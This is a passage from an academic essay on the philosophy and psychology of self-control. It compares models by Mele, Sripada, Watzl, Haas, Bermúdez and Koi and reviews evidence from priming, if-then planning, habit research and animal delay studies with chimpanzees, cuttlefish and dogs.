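To support the first step, Watzl cites a 2010 study by Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, in which the time people spent looking at each of two images largely predicted which one they chose. A large effect remained when the researchers controlled for how much people liked the images. The study supports a link between attention and choice, but its participants were not resisting a temptation.

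The second step is more doubtful. If Christina wants the cookie with a strength of 8, we would expect her to want to keep looking at it nearly as much. Watzl points out that people have preferences about attention and act on them, as when a concertgoer chooses to follow the flute through a loud orchestra. This shows that such preferences exist, but not that one can prevail when a strong desire favours attending to something else. Watzl's solution, like Mele's, therefore requires the desire to keep looking at the cookie to be weaker than the desire to eat it.

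Watzl, though, clearly distinguishes Christina from someone who forgets the cookie because she suddenly remembers her overdue taxes. Christina turns her attention away on purpose, and may do so because she believes she should go for the run. She doesn't have to focus on her reasons. She could think about a song instead, just as the student could get out of bed by planning breakfast.

### Beating a desire that stays strongest

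In all these cases, the agent escapes by shifting the balance of her desires or by disconnecting one of them from action. Sripada thinks that people can do something harder, which is to resist a desire while it is still their strongest. Mike has been terrified of dogs since a Labrador bit him as a child. He is sitting on his boss's sofa, hoping to make a good impression, when her Labrador walks up and paws at his legs. He wants above all to flee, but he judges that this would create a scene, so he makes himself stay put for several minutes until his boss removes the dog.

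Sripada calls this "full-blooded" willpower. Mike's desire to flee is his strongest throughout, but he intentionally prevents himself from acting on it and never begins to get up. Sripada argues that Mele can't allow for this, because Mike would have to start fleeing before he could order himself to stop. Haas thinks this overstates the problem, since Mele can explain how some people stop themselves before they begin to act, but agrees that Mele has difficulty explaining the minutes Mike spends on the sofa. On Mele's view, an order that works makes the desire to stay stronger, so the desire to flee is no longer Mike's strongest.

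The story doesn't show that full-blooded willpower exists, because fleeing remains Mike's strongest desire only by stipulation. Mike would feel terrified as he sat still, and his boss would see a terrified man sitting still. One would expect the same if his desire to stay had become stronger than his desire to flee while his fear felt as bad as before.

To explain how such willpower is possible, Sripada divides the mind into two motivational systems. The deliberative system weighs options and judges what is best, all things considered. The emotional system produces fear, anger, hunger and cravings, which arise automatically and can persist even when the person judges them unwarranted. Only the deliberative system can initiate willpower, and only desires within that system count for or against using it. Sally might have a desire to use willpower, with a strength of 6, and a desire to avoid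 the effort, with a strength of 3, so she uses it. Her desire for the pie has a strength of 8, but it does not count because it belongs to the emotional system.

The craving can still affect what happens. Jill resists salty snacks every afternoon, but one day, after missing breakfast and lunch, she tries as usual and fails. Jack knows from experience that he will struggle and then give in, so he eats the whole pie to spare himself the distress. His craving influences his decision only through his thoughts about it. Mack sees a Labrador in the street and runs before he has a chance to use willpower.

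This explains why Sally tries to resist, but not how a desire with a strength of 6 can defeat one with a strength of 8. Sripada answers that the weaker desire triggers a separate process that suppresses the stronger one. According to Haas, his principle is that the power of this process can't be credited to the desire that triggered it. Similarly, someone too weak to lift a car can raise it with a jack without becoming any stronger.

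This solution relies on explicit judgement more than any of the others. Willpower starts from a verdict about what to do, which the agent reaches by weighing reasons or by estimating how desirable the outcomes are. Mack can't use it because he never reaches a verdict. But Sripada adds that his way of dividing the mind may be wrong, and that full-blooded willpower requires only that the mind be divided somehow. One could keep two systems and have the regulating one work from a goal instead of a verdict about reasons.

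Haas agrees that the mind contains several systems but objects that Sripada gives no rule for which of them controls action. Without such a rule, Sally might both decide to eat the pie and decide not to. Haas takes a rule from the decision sciences, where researchers distinguish at least three systems. A hardwired system approaches rewards and withdraws from threats. A model-based system works out the consequences of possible actions. A model-free system relies on stored values that reflect how well actions turned out before. Each system partially assesses the options and estimates how accurate its assessment is likely to be. The system with the highest estimated accuracy then determines the choice, and the others shut down.

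With invented numbers, and leaving out the hardwired system, Sally's situation might look like this:

| System | Value of eating | Value of refraining | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 8 | 2 | 90% |
| Model-based | 4 | 6 | 70% |

Sally eats the pie because the model-free system has the higher accuracy, not because 8 is the highest value in the table. In a strange restaurant, where her past experience is a poorer guide, that system's accuracy might drop to 50%. The model-based system would then take over and she would refrain. She would still be taking the action to which the system in control assigned the highest value. The 8 would no longer have been a factor when she acted, so she wouldn't have overcome it. Haas concludes that, barring accidents, nobody can act against their strongest desire, but that people can control *very* strong desires and can do so better if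 they understand how their choices come about.

Haas makes this conclusion conditional on systematically building the best current science into the philosophy of action, and cites alternative proposals about how the systems interact. The argument also relies on redefining the strongest desire as the option that the winning system values most. Under that definition, it is hardly possible to resist one's strongest desire. Sripada could reply that by Sally's temptation he means the option with a value of 8 in the other system, whether or not it has dropped out.

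On Haas's model, rational self-control doesn't require explicit reasons. The model-based system represents what would happen if Sally ate the pie, but it doesn't have to represent this as a reason, and she doesn't have to be aware of it. The model-free system could also come to favour refusing if that had gone well often enough. Sally would then be like Sue in the case where her winter cough has put her off cigarettes.

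### Holding out from moment to moment

In his 2021 account, Sripada looks at what happens within fractions of a second. In the Stroop task, people see a colour word printed in coloured ink and have to name the colour of the ink. When the word "red" appears in blue ink, they have to hold back a tendency to read the word. They know the instructions, but the tendency comes back even after hundreds of trials. Sripada calls it a response pulse, a brief state that will produce a response within a few hundred milliseconds unless something stops it. People stop response pulses by inhibiting a movement, redirecting attention, or suppressing a memory or thought, which psychologists call cognitive control.

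An emotion or craving produces a long stream of such pulses. Sripada imagines a man seething in his cubicle after his boss humiliated him at a meeting. He keeps noticing his co-workers' voices and replaying the meeting, and it now seems to him that telling his boss off would be deeply satisfying. He can't switch off his anger directly, but he can bring his attention back each time it strays. On this account, exercising self-control means performing a skilled sequence of these small actions. If that is right, Sally can deal separately with a glance at the cart, a thought of the first bite and a hand that starts to move, and she doesn't have to win a single contest of 6 against 8.

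She also has to select a way of resisting. Sripada draws on research that explains this by an unconscious estimate of the "expected value of control". In a simple form:

expected value = (chance of success × benefit) − cost of the effort

Suppose refraining is worth 10 to Sally. Looking away has a 60% chance of working and a downside of 2, so its expected value is 4. Staring at the pie and saying "no" has a 70% chance of working but a downside of 5, so its expected value is 2. Sally therefore looks away. The estimate reflects goals she is holding in mind, such as keeping to her diet, but it doesn't require her to think about why she has those goals or weigh anything consciously.

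The Stroop task may have little to do with temptation, since it involves no craving. *Self-Control as Hybrid Skill*, by Mylopoulos and Pacherie, distinguishes "hot" obstacles to doing what one intends, such as cravings, from "cold" ones, such as habits. In their example of a cold obstacle, Joseph means to stop at the dry cleaner but follows his usual route and ends up at home. Sripada admits that resisting temptation and doing the Stroop task look different, but says his account predicts that people who are worse at tasks like Stroop will also be worse at self-control in everyday life. People with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) do score substantially lower on several such tasks. Among people without psychiatric disorders, the correlations between task performance and everyday self-control are modest. Koi's *Attention and self-control* (2026) adds that laboratory tests of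 inhibition have limited reliability when the same people repeat them, and are of limited use for predicting self-control outside the laboratory. The evidence therefore supports Sripada's account better for serious impairments than for ordinary differences between people.

Koi also argues that self-control begins before any of these actions. Sue might accept a cigarette in mid-conversation and smoke half of it before she registers that this is what she resolved not to do. Until then, she can't even try to resist. Koi calls the missing step conflict detection and holds that every form of self-control depends on it. It involves the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, and the attention circuit that makes people notice a loud bang whether they want to or not. People can't detect a conflict at will either, but they can make detection more likely by changing their circumstances.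 For example, Sue might ask her friend to keep his cigarettes in a tin that rattles. Koi suggests that some failures that look like weak control, including some in ADHD, may be failures to detect a conflict.

Sripada's account already includes a monitoring mechanism that detects conflicts between response pulses and goals, and he places it in the same region of the brain. Koi objects to treating self-control *solely* as top-down control. If Koi is right, Smith and Kennett were right that self-control involves something other than action, though it doesn't follow that the rest of it is passive too. Self-control could hardly consist entirely of actions, because if Sue had to decide to notice the conflict, she would already have to be aware of something that required a decision.

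Detecting a conflict requires a commitment and something that pulls against it. Sue's resolution not to smoke can conflict with her temptation to smoke even if she doesn't represent any fact as counting against smoking. The reasons may have influenced her earlier, when she made the resolution.

If a person notices conflicts involuntarily and an unconscious estimate selects her response, it is unclear what is left for her to do. Juan Pablo Bermúdez compares her to someone in a self-driving car, who chooses the destination and presses a button but has no control over the driving. He contrasts this with Tom, who is saving for a house with his husband when he finds a rare Burgundy on sale. Tom tries to imagine opening the door of their new home, but the bottle is too tempting. He turns to his shopping list, but there is wine all around him. Finally he phones his husband, who sternly reminds him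 that they have enough wine at home, and Tom resists the temptation.

Bermúdez thinks Tom guides himself by flexible practical reasoning, the kind people use to imagine where a sofa could go. Tom already intends to save, but in the shop he has to work out how, and he draws on images and feelings as well as thoughts he could put into words. He settles on a method and carries it out through well-practised routines while keeping track of how it is going.

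On the "strength model" of self-control, which Mylopoulos and Pacherie discuss, effort uses up a limited supply of energy. In a typical experiment, people sit in front of radishes and cookies, eat only the radishes, and then try to solve an unsolvable puzzle. Many studies reported that people did worse on a second task if the first had required self-control, but a 2015 meta-analysis that corrected for problems in an earlier meta-analysis found no such effect. Bermúdez treats the feeling of effort as information about how demanding a method of self-control will be. People estimate this unconsciously, and the estimate can reach awareness as a feeling that prompts them to look for a less demanding method. Tom can give up on picturing his new front door because it feels like too much of a struggle, without thinking "this is too demanding".

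Bermúdez cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which young children could eat one treat now or wait and get two. Children told to think of a marshmallow as a fluffy cloud waited about 13 minutes on average, while those told to think about its chewy sweetness waited less than 5. He also cites meta-analyses which found that people resist temptation better if they have made a specific plan of the form "if this happens, I will do that". These results show that how people picture a temptation and plan for it matters, but not that they reason consciously while resisting it, since the experimenters gave the children their method and people make if-then plans in advance.

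Bermúdez calls flexible practical reasoning conscious, but Tom is reasoning about how to resist the wine, not whether to buy it. Bermúdez also says that long practice can make this reasoning sensitive to reasons that the agent doesn't represent in propositional form when she acts. The model therefore requires the agent to choose a method consciously, but not to be conscious of her reasons for resisting in the first place. It also assumes that Tom is motivated to resist, so it needs one of the other solutions to the paradox to explain why he is. People who get better at this skill use it less, because they learn to stay away from the wine section.

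### What the models require of reasons

The table compares the models on whether control is an action and what part reasons play in it.

| Model | Is control an action? | Does it need an explicit reason? | Must the reason be conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Kennett: a tendency towards coherence | No | At most a judgement about what to do | No |
| Mele: a further small action | Yes | A better judgement, though the self-command need not mention a reason | Ian's judgement is conscious, but it works through vividness |
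| Sripada: the divided mind | Yes | Yes, a verdict that comes from practical reasoning | The verdict is conscious in his cases; the reasons behind it need not stay in mind |
| Sripada: response pulses | Yes | No, a goal is enough | No |
| Watzl: attention | Yes | A belief about which option is better | No |
| Bermúdez: skill | Yes | No, feelings and images can guide it | The choice of method is conscious; the reasons for resisting need not be |
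| Haas: winner takes all | Yes, but never against the strongest desire | No | No |
| Koi: conflict detection | Not at first | No, a commitment is enough | No |

The four models with a "no" in the third column are the most compatible with rational self-control without explicit reasons. Smith and Kennett, Mele and Watzl describe agents who have a verdict about what to do but don't need to be able to list reasons for it. Even the verdict may be unnecessary. Ian could tell himself to get up because he had promised to paint the shed, and Christina could look away because she had resolved to run, even if neither still thought it best. Only the divided-mind account makes a verdict part of the mechanism.

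None of this makes self-control rational by itself. Cognitive control that protects whatever goal a person has in mind would also help Bruce go through with the break-in, and would protect a goal that a hypnotist had given him. The goal or commitment must also respond to the agent's reasons, and the models differ in how quickly it could do so. Suppose Sally's doctor phones during dessert to say that he mistakenly based her diet on another patient's results. On the divided-mind account, her verdict changes and she no longer has a motive to use willpower. On the later account, she stops suppressing the pulses once she drops the goal. On Haas's model, how quickly she responds depends on which system is in control. A model-based system could take the news into account at once, but if she has been refusing dessert by model-free control, she may go on refusing until enough good desserts have changed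 the stored values.

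## Evidence of self-control without deliberation in people and other animals

Psychologists who call self-control "automatic" may mean that people exercise it without noticing the temptation, their goal or their own response. They may instead mean that people exercise it without deliberating, or only that it takes no effort. Someone who waves away a tempting offer in mid-conversation can be aware of the offer and of her response without deliberating. Someone who spent an hour last night deciding to skip dessert may find it effortless to skip it today, although her reasons were explicit. Evidence only that self-control took no effort therefore doesn't show whether it requires explicit reasons.

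### Temptations that call up a goal

Ayelet Fishbach, Ronald Friedman and Arie Kruglanski (2003) ran five studies to find out what a temptation brings to mind. In the basic method, a word flashes on a screen too briefly for people to read, and they then have to recognise a second word as fast as they can. If "cake" makes a dieter quicker to recognise "diet", the temptation has brought her goal closer to mind. Peláez-Fernández and Extremera describe this as activating the goal without conscious effort. The effect was stronger in people who were good at keeping to the goal. Flashing "diet" did not bring cake to mind and, if anything, kept it out. In the last study, dieters sat in a room with magazines about fattening food, about dieting or about neither, then chose a chocolate bar or an apple as a parting gift. Those who had sat with the food magazines chose the apple more often than those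 who had sat with the neutral ones.

The flashed words are evidence of a process without awareness, but they only make another word easier to recognise. Choosing the apple is closer to self-control, but the dieters could see the magazines, knew what they were choosing, and may well have thought about their weight. The effect could still matter for what Koi calls conflict detection, since a dieter can notice that cake conflicts with her diet only if the diet comes to mind.

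Temptation may not bring the goal of dieting to mind for many dieters. Wolfgang Stroebe's goal conflict model, described in In-Mind's *Successful Dieting in Tempting Environments*, predicts that the smell of pizza will make a dieter think about the pleasure of eating and stop thinking about the diet. *Why dieters fail* (Stroebe, Mensink and colleagues, 2007), which Kruglanski also co-wrote, tests this model. Temptation could still bring the goal to mind in dieters who succeed while suppressing it in those who fail. The effect would then be limited to successful dieters, and not everybody could rely on it.

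Attempts to repeat the original finding have cast doubt on its one-way pattern, in which temptations bring goals to mind but not the reverse. *Temptations toward behaviors minimizing energetic costs (BMEC) automatically activate physical activity goals* (2017), whose first experiment had 46 sports-science students, reported that chances to save energy bring exercise to mind in successful exercisers. In *Does exposure to sedentary temptations activate physical activity goals?* (2023), de Chanaleilles, Chalabaev and colleagues tested a larger sample of 257 people. Words about sitting around made words about exercise easier to recognise, but the reverse was also true. They add that another recent, high-powered study failed to find the one-way pattern for academic goals.

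This matters because the one-way pattern was the main sign that the process serves the goal. If "sofa" and "running" each bring the other to mind, the two may simply be associated, like salt and pepper. Such an association would remind a runner of her sofa as readily as it reminds her to run.

Other studies look at movement and attention. Fishbach and Shah (2006), in *Self-control in action*, asked people to push or pull a lever in response to words. People pushed faster for temptations such as partying, and pulled faster for goals such as studying. They moved the lever consciously, but the difference in speed suggests that they tended to avoid temptations without deliberating. However, moving a lever in response to a word is very different from resisting an actual temptation. Vogt (2025), in *Seeing conflict*, reports three studies in which people paid less early attention to a temptation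 once they had identified its conflict with a goal. People may need to recognise that something is a temptation before their attention adjusts, even if they don't then decide to look away.

### Goals set off by a flyer

Papies and Aarts, in *Automatic self-regulation*, describe an experiment that is closer to resisting temptation in everyday life. Researchers handed shoppers entering a grocery store either a flyer with words related to dieting or a control flyer, and later checked their purchases. Overweight shoppers bought fewer unhealthy snacks if they had received the dieting flyer. Shoppers of normal weight, who presumably cared less about dieting, bought the same amount with either flyer. The effect did not depend on how much people thought about the flyer, and Papies and Aarts infer that it did not require conscious awareness.

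That inference goes too far if it concerns awareness of the diet itself. A shopper can forget the flyer and still stop in front of the crisps, think "I'm supposed to be losing weight", and walk on. The study is evidence that people needn't be aware of what triggered their self-control, but it doesn't show that they resisted without deliberating. It also suggests that the response depended on what people cared about, since the same flyer had no effect on people without a dieting goal.

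Many findings of this kind have turned out to be fragile. In a well-known 2001 experiment, John Bargh and colleagues had students solve word puzzles containing words such as "strive" and "succeed", and reported that the students then did better on a demanding task. Harris, Coburn and colleagues repeated the procedure with 98 people and found no effect. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, pooled 352 results from 133 studies of how incidental words affect behaviour, and found a small average effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Such words therefore probably influence behaviour a little on average, but most of the behaviours studied don't involve resisting anything, so the average is weak evidence about self-control.

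### Plans of the form "if X, then Y"

Suppose Sally tells herself before dinner, "If the dessert cart comes, I will order coffee." The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls such a plan an implementation intention. It links a response to a situation in advance, which is supposed to save Sally from having to decide when the cart comes.

Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis pooled 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which means that the average person who made a plan did better than about three quarters of those who didn't. *The when and how of planning*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, covers 642 tests. The effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome, and were larger when people used the if-then form, rehearsed the plan and were strongly motivated.

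Plans seem to help less with resisting temptation than with doing something good. In a 2011 review of studies on eating, Adriaanse and colleagues found an effect size of 0.51 for eating more healthy food but only 0.29 for eating less unhealthy food. Planning also fails sometimes. In a study of 877 gym members, Carrera and colleagues (2018) asked some of them to choose the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks. These members went to the gym no more often than the others, perhaps partly because picking times is a weaker form of planning than "if X, I will do Y".

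Bayer and colleagues (2009) found that a cue named in a plan can speed up the planned response even when it appears too briefly for people to see. This is evidence that people can respond to a cue without being aware of it, but the laboratory task involved no strong craving to resist. Sally, unlike the participants, would be aware of the cue, since she would see the cart and hear herself order coffee, but she wouldn't deliberate.

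People form these plans consciously, however, and usually have explicit reasons for making them. Like resolutions, the plans are evidence only against the view that a person must have her reasons in mind when she acts. Their effects also seem to depend on the goals behind them. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer (2005) found in one study that plans helped only people who were strongly committed to the goal, and in another that plans helped only when the goal had been activated. If the same holds for Sally's plan about dessert, it should lose most of its effect once her doctor tells her she needn't diet.

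### People who seldom have to resist

Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues (2012) prompted 205 adults at intervals over a week to report what they wanted at that moment, whether the desire conflicted with another goal, and whether they resisted it. They collected 7,827 reports of desires. Personality affected how strong people's desires were and how often these conflicted with their goals more than it affected whether they resisted. The situation, such as having been drinking or being with people who had already given in, made more difference to whether they resisted.

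Some evidence suggests that good self-control depends more on experiencing less temptation than on resisting it well. *What's So Great About Self Control* tracked students' temptations, efforts at control and progress towards their goals over a semester. Students who experienced more temptation made less progress, but how much effort they put into resisting made no detectable difference. In four studies in *Saying No to Temptation*, people who pursued a goal because they wanted to, not because they felt they had to, were less attracted to whatever threatened it, rather than simply better at resisting the attraction.

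Habit may explain much of people's self-control without deliberation. Brian Galla and Angela Duckworth (2015) found in six studies, with a total of 2,274 participants, that people who scored high on self-control had stronger good habits, such as studying at a regular time or going to bed on time. These habits statistically accounted for much of the link between self-control and doing well. The studies relied heavily on self-reports, and this kind of analysis can't establish causation. People who find it easy to control themselves may find it easier to build habits.

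This is strong evidence that successful people often make little *effort*. It is weaker evidence of self-control without deliberation, because if a habit keeps the temptation from arising, the person has nothing to control at the time. A student who always goes straight from class to the library may never be tempted by the café. Her habit might be diachronic self-control if she set it up for that purpose. Otherwise it is just a good habit, much as Sue just has a weak desire when her cough has put her off cigarettes. Wenzel (2026), in *Beyond Resistance*, suggests that people high in self-control may also choose better moments to indulge, but leaves open whether they do so intentionally.

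Strong habits also tend to persist when people change their minds. Papies and Aarts review studies in which people's intentions predicted their behaviour when their habits were weak but not when they were strong. A runner with a strong habit may set off at seven even though she meant to rest her knee. Habit therefore seems a doubtful basis for rational self-control unless something monitors it. Gillebaart and de Ridder, in *Positioning self-control in a dual-systems framework*, argue that self-control emerges from fast, automatic processes and slow, deliberate ones together. On this view, habit gets the runner out of the door every morning, and she deliberates when her knee hurts.

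However, the Association for Psychological Science's *Want To Resist Temptation?* reports research by Loran Nordgren and Eileen Chou, who concluded that someone facing a temptation may do better not to stop and think. If the student in her warm bed stopped to think, she would start weighing the reasons for staying there.

### Control without consciousness

Suhler and Churchland (2009), in *Control: Conscious and Otherwise*, argue that people can control themselves without being conscious of their reasons. They reply to what they call the Frail Control hypothesis, which they associate with the philosopher John Doris. It holds that people who don't know what is influencing them have little control over what they do and may often have an excuse. Doris draws on experiments in which trivial circumstances had large effects. In one, passers-by who had just found a dime were 22 times more likely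 to help a woman who had dropped some papers.

Suhler and Churchland think this overstates the role of consciousness. Whether to help pick up some papers is a minor choice, and people hold much more firmly to goals they care about. When something interrupts an important task, people keep having intrusive thoughts about it until they return to it, which suggests that unconscious processes keep the goal active. Skilled drivers and gardeners attend to their overall aim and to unexpected hazards, and do the steps in between by routine. Even strong influences from the environment needn't determine what a person does, because the prefrontal cortex can bias activity elsewhere in the brain towards the person's goals.

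They then propose to define control by the state of the brain, whether or not the processes involved are conscious. The brain regions and pathways that support control must be intact, and the relevant chemicals must be at suitable levels. They picture each chemical as one dimension of a space, part of which counts as being "in control". Somebody with low serotonin can still fall inside that part if her other levels are normal. A spy whose captors show her the instruments of torture may fall outside it, but someone who finds a dime does not.

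A normal brain isn't enough for *rational* self-control, however. Ben's brain may be working normally when the green paint turns him away from the betting shop, and so may Bruce's when he steadies himself for the break-in. Suhler and Churchland are mainly interested in responsibility, and their definition may suit that purpose, but it doesn't distinguish a person who responds to her reasons from one who responds to something else. They also appeal to the idea that conscious control uses up a limited resource, which has lost support since they wrote.

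Commenting on Suhler and Churchland, Eddy Nahmias agrees that automatic processes can serve people well. But he worries that circumstances can lead people to act against what they take to be good reasons, and that they then invent reasons to fit what they did. In one experiment he mentions, people who believed they were late walked past a man slumped over and moaning. He thinks unconscious influence is a problem only when the person would reject it if she knew about it.

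Another commentator, Martin Roth, asks whether the person must consciously acknowledge the reason, or acknowledge it *as* a reason. Suhler and Churchland say that habits and skills guide action robustly enough to count as genuine reasons, and that people often cite them later to explain what they did. Roth notes that Suhler and Churchland don't seem to require the person to accept that explanation. If they don't, their view allows people to be guided well by something they would never count as a good reason.

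Nahmias proposes that automatic control can get its rationality from earlier thought. He thinks people can decide how they want to act and train themselves until they do so without thinking, as a tennis player plans and rehearses her response to an approach shot so that she needn't consider it during the match. Levy defends a related view, that someone is responsible for an action only if she was conscious of its goal just before she acted or, if she acted from habit, while she was learning the habit.

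This fits Sally's plan for the dessert cart very well. It fits Ana less well, because losing her wages made her wary of any situation in which she could lose them again. She decided to give up betting, but she may never have thought about card games. It would be odd to call her response to a card game irrational for that reason, since she is responding to the same danger that her decision addressed.

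A response that began in conscious planning can also stop being sensitive to reasons. Sue's therapist taught her to picture cancerous lungs, and the image could keep appearing after her reason for picturing them had gone. Earlier planning connects an action to the reasons the person had then. For the action to be rational now, something has to keep it responsive to the person's current reasons. This could be conscious reflection, as Nahmias might prefer, or more experience of the kind that taught Ana. Levy could reply that Ana's case shows only control, and that she isn't responsible for leaving the card game unless she knows why she leaves. That is a reasonable position about responsibility, but Levy would be accepting that she can control herself.

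### Animals that wait

If animals can control themselves in response to reasons, this ability is unlikely to depend on earlier conscious planning, at least in species distantly related to humans, such as cuttlefish.

Theodore Evans and Michael Beran (2007) tested four chimpanzees with a container into which sweets dropped one after another. A chimpanzee could take the container at any time, but then no more sweets came. In one condition the chimpanzees had toys and could reach the sweets, in another they could reach the sweets but had no toys, and in a third they had toys but couldn't reach the sweets. They waited longer to take the container when they had toys. They also played with the toys more when the sweets were within reach, which is when a distraction would help them most. If they had only been playing for fun, it shouldn't have mattered whether they could reach the sweets.

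The toys help the chimpanzees wait, much as the shopping list was meant to help Tom in the wine shop. But the chimpanzees may not be using the toys for that purpose. A simpler explanation is that sweets within reach may excite them, and they may then fiddle with whatever is nearby, which happens to make waiting easier. To rule this out, researchers would want to check whether chimpanzees fetch a toy before the sweets start to fall. With four animals, the study is good evidence that distraction helps chimpanzees wait and suggestive evidence that they distract themselves in order to wait. It can't show whether they deliberated, because chimpanzees can't report their reasoning.

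Researchers can test whether an animal has more than a fixed tolerance of delay by changing what it gets for waiting. An animal with a fixed limit of a minute will wait for a minute and then give up, even if there is nothing to wait for. An animal that responds to reasons should stop waiting when it no longer gains anything by it.

Alexandra Schnell and colleagues (2021) tested whether six cuttlefish would wait for better food. Each animal could see a piece of raw prawn in one chamber and a live shrimp, which it preferred, in another. It had learned to tell from the shape on each door when that chamber would open. The prawn was available at once and the shrimp only after a delay, and a cuttlefish that took the prawn lost the shrimp. The cuttlefish managed to wait between 50 and 130 seconds, depending on the animal. When the shape on the shrimp's door meant that it would never open, they took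 the prawn, so they waited when there was something to gain and were not just slow to attack.

The cuttlefish responded to a fact that counts in favour of waiting, but they need not have represented it as a reason. Training could have made waiting attractive when they saw the shape for "later" but not when they saw the shape for "never". That would be model-free control, without any thought of the shrimp as a reason to wait. The cuttlefish that waited longest also learned faster in a separate task, in which the experimenters swapped the rewarded and unrewarded signals. This fits the idea that flexible learners are better at waiting, although a sample of six animals provides only weak evidence.

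Longer waiting is also not necessarily a sign of better self-control. Alexandra Rosati and colleagues (2007) offered chimpanzees and people a choice between two pieces of food now and six in two minutes. The chimpanzees waited in 72% of trials and the people in 19%. Presumably the people could have resisted the smaller reward but didn't think a few more pieces were worth a two-minute wait. If so, taking it was not a failure of self-control.

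In the largest comparison between species, Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave two tasks to 567 animals of 36 species. In one, the animal learned to reach food inside an opaque cylinder from the side. The experimenters then replaced it with a transparent cylinder, and the animal had to go to the side again instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. In the other, the animal repeatedly found food under one cup, watched the experimenter move the food to another cup, and then had to search under the new cup. Species with larger absolute brain size tended to do better, as did primate species with more varied diets.

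The animals that bumped into the cylinder wanted the same food as those that went round it. Neither group had to give anything up or wait longer than it took to walk to the side. In Mylopoulos and Pacherie's terms, the obstacle to self-control here is closer to a cold one, a ready response that gets in the way, than to a craving. The cylinder task measures something that self-control may need, much as the Stroop task does in people, but it doesn't measure responsiveness to reasons for waiting or tolerance of delay. The link with brain size also has exceptions. Kabadayi and colleagues (2016) found that ravens, whose brains are small, did as well on the cylinder task as great apes.

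Some animals seem to give up food for the sake of another animal. *Can Nonhuman Animals Be Moral Agents?* (Simoneau-Gilbert, 2025) describes a 1964 experiment in which rhesus monkeys could operate a device that gave them food but also gave another monkey a painful shock. Most of them held back, and one refused to eat for five days and another for twelve. They were certainly resisting hunger, but it isn't clear that they were controlling themselves, because the sight of a monkey in pain may simply have put them off more than the food attracted them. Simoneau-Gilbert distinguishes an animal's access to moral facts, such as the badness of another's pain, from its capacity to control itself, and thinks that animals can have both to some degree. The experiment is better evidence of access to moral facts than of self-control. Evidence of self-control would need to include some sign that the monkeys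 had settled on not operating the device and still felt drawn to operate it.

### Do any of these animals respond to reasons as reasons?

Melis and Monsó don't think that efficient behaviour is enough for rationality. Starlings maximise the energy they gain by walking to food that is very close and flying to food that is further off. But if efficiency were enough, they say, even a digestive system could count as rational. Unreflective responsiveness, which they distinguish from reflective responsiveness, requires the animal itself to be guided by what it perceives or believes. For example, a thirsty gazelle who sees no predators at a waterhole believes that it is safe to drink. When she hears a rustle in the bushes, she changes her mind and runs. She treats the rustle as evidence without representing it *as* evidence.

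Melis and Monsó support this with experiments. Rats opt out of a test when the evidence is too poor, and great apes double-check where food is if the stakes are high or checking is easy. The cuttlefish, which wait for a shrimp they can get but not for one they can't, would be a practical counterpart to these cases. If they believe that waiting will bring a shrimp, that belief would play the same role as the gazelle's belief about the waterhole.

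To show that some animals also respond *reflectively*, Melis and Monsó look at how they react to evidence that other evidence is unreliable. Suppose Amy says that it is raining. If you look out and see blue sky, you have a reason to believe that it isn't. Learning instead that Amy is unreliable gives you no reason to believe either that it is raining or that it isn't, but it does give you a reason to trust her word less. Philosophers call this second kind of fact an undermining defeater. Melis and Monsó argue that an animal that responds to one must be evaluating its evidence, and so treating it as evidence.

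In a study by Takaoka and colleagues (2015), a person pointed dogs to the container that held food, then sometimes pointed to the empty one, and then pointed correctly again. In the last phase, the dogs tended to ignore the pointing, but they followed it if a new person did it. They behaved as if they thought the first person was unreliable and the new one wasn't.

Niederl and Virányi (2026), in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, reply that the study can't show this. The dogs learned that the person was unreliable by following her finger and finding nothing. That experience could equally have weakened the association between *her* pointing and food, or left them with bad feelings about her. Either would explain why they ignored her and followed the stranger. Niederl and Virányi call this the Acquisition Problem. If an animal learns that a source is unreliable by being let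 down by it, its later caution is no evidence that it is evaluating evidence, because a simpler explanation predicts the same caution.

Niederl and Virányi raise the same objection to a study in which chimpanzees saw grapes through lenses that made the small grape look big and the big one small. The chimpanzees learned to choose the grape that looked smaller. They may have understood that it only *looked* smaller, but after several disappointments they could also have learned a rule of thumb to avoid the big-looking grape in the box. Niederl and Virányi suspect that a 2025 study by Schleihauf and colleagues of how chimpanzees revise their beliefs has a similar weakness.

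Self-control is hard to interpret in children as well as in animals. In 2013, Celeste Kidd and colleagues gave 28 young children a version of the marshmallow test. Beforehand, an adult promised each child better art supplies, then either brought them or came back and apologized. Children who got the supplies waited about twelve minutes on average for the second marshmallow, and the others waited about three. It seems sensible not to wait for someone who breaks promises, and the children had to apply what they had learned about art supplies to marshmallows. But the same adult made both promises, and a disappointed child may have been too upset to wait. We readily assume the children thought the promise was unreliable because we know that children of that age can often say such things.

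Niederl and Virányi are sympathetic to the idea that animals can reflect on reasons, and they propose better tests of it. In one, an animal might learn that someone is unreliable by watching them mislead another animal, without being misled itself. Another would test whether animals respond to reasons that change the force of other reasons. An animal chooses between a transparent tunnel and an opaque one, both leading to food. Opacity is a reason to choose a tunnel only when a competitor is watching. If the animal has learned about the food, the tunnels and the competitor separately, and picks the opaque tunnel the first time it encounters them together, no rule learned in training can explain its choice.

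This second test would be more useful here than anything about pointing, because it concerns what to do. It could also test self-control if the animal had to pass by food visible in the transparent tunnel. But it may not settle whether the animal represents a reason *as* a reason. Niederl and Virányi count an animal as seeing a fact as a reason if the fact competently attracts it to do what the fact favours. They point out that adults hardly ever apply the concept of favouring explicitly either. By this low standard, the animal could pass without anything like the thought "this counts in favour", the kind of thought that "explicit" refers to here. A sceptic such as Korsgaard would presumably require more.

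*Practically Rational Animals* (Hegarty, 2025) starts from invention. Some birds bend a piece of wire into a hook to pull up food. Hegarty argues that if a bird works this out for itself, it has to represent a hook that doesn't yet exist and combine this with its goal. He thinks the best explanation is that the bird also represents itself, without needing concepts to do so. So if animals reason practically when they invent things, they are probably self-conscious. Hegarty contrasts this with cases in which natural selection, rather than the individual's own thinking, has combined the representations.

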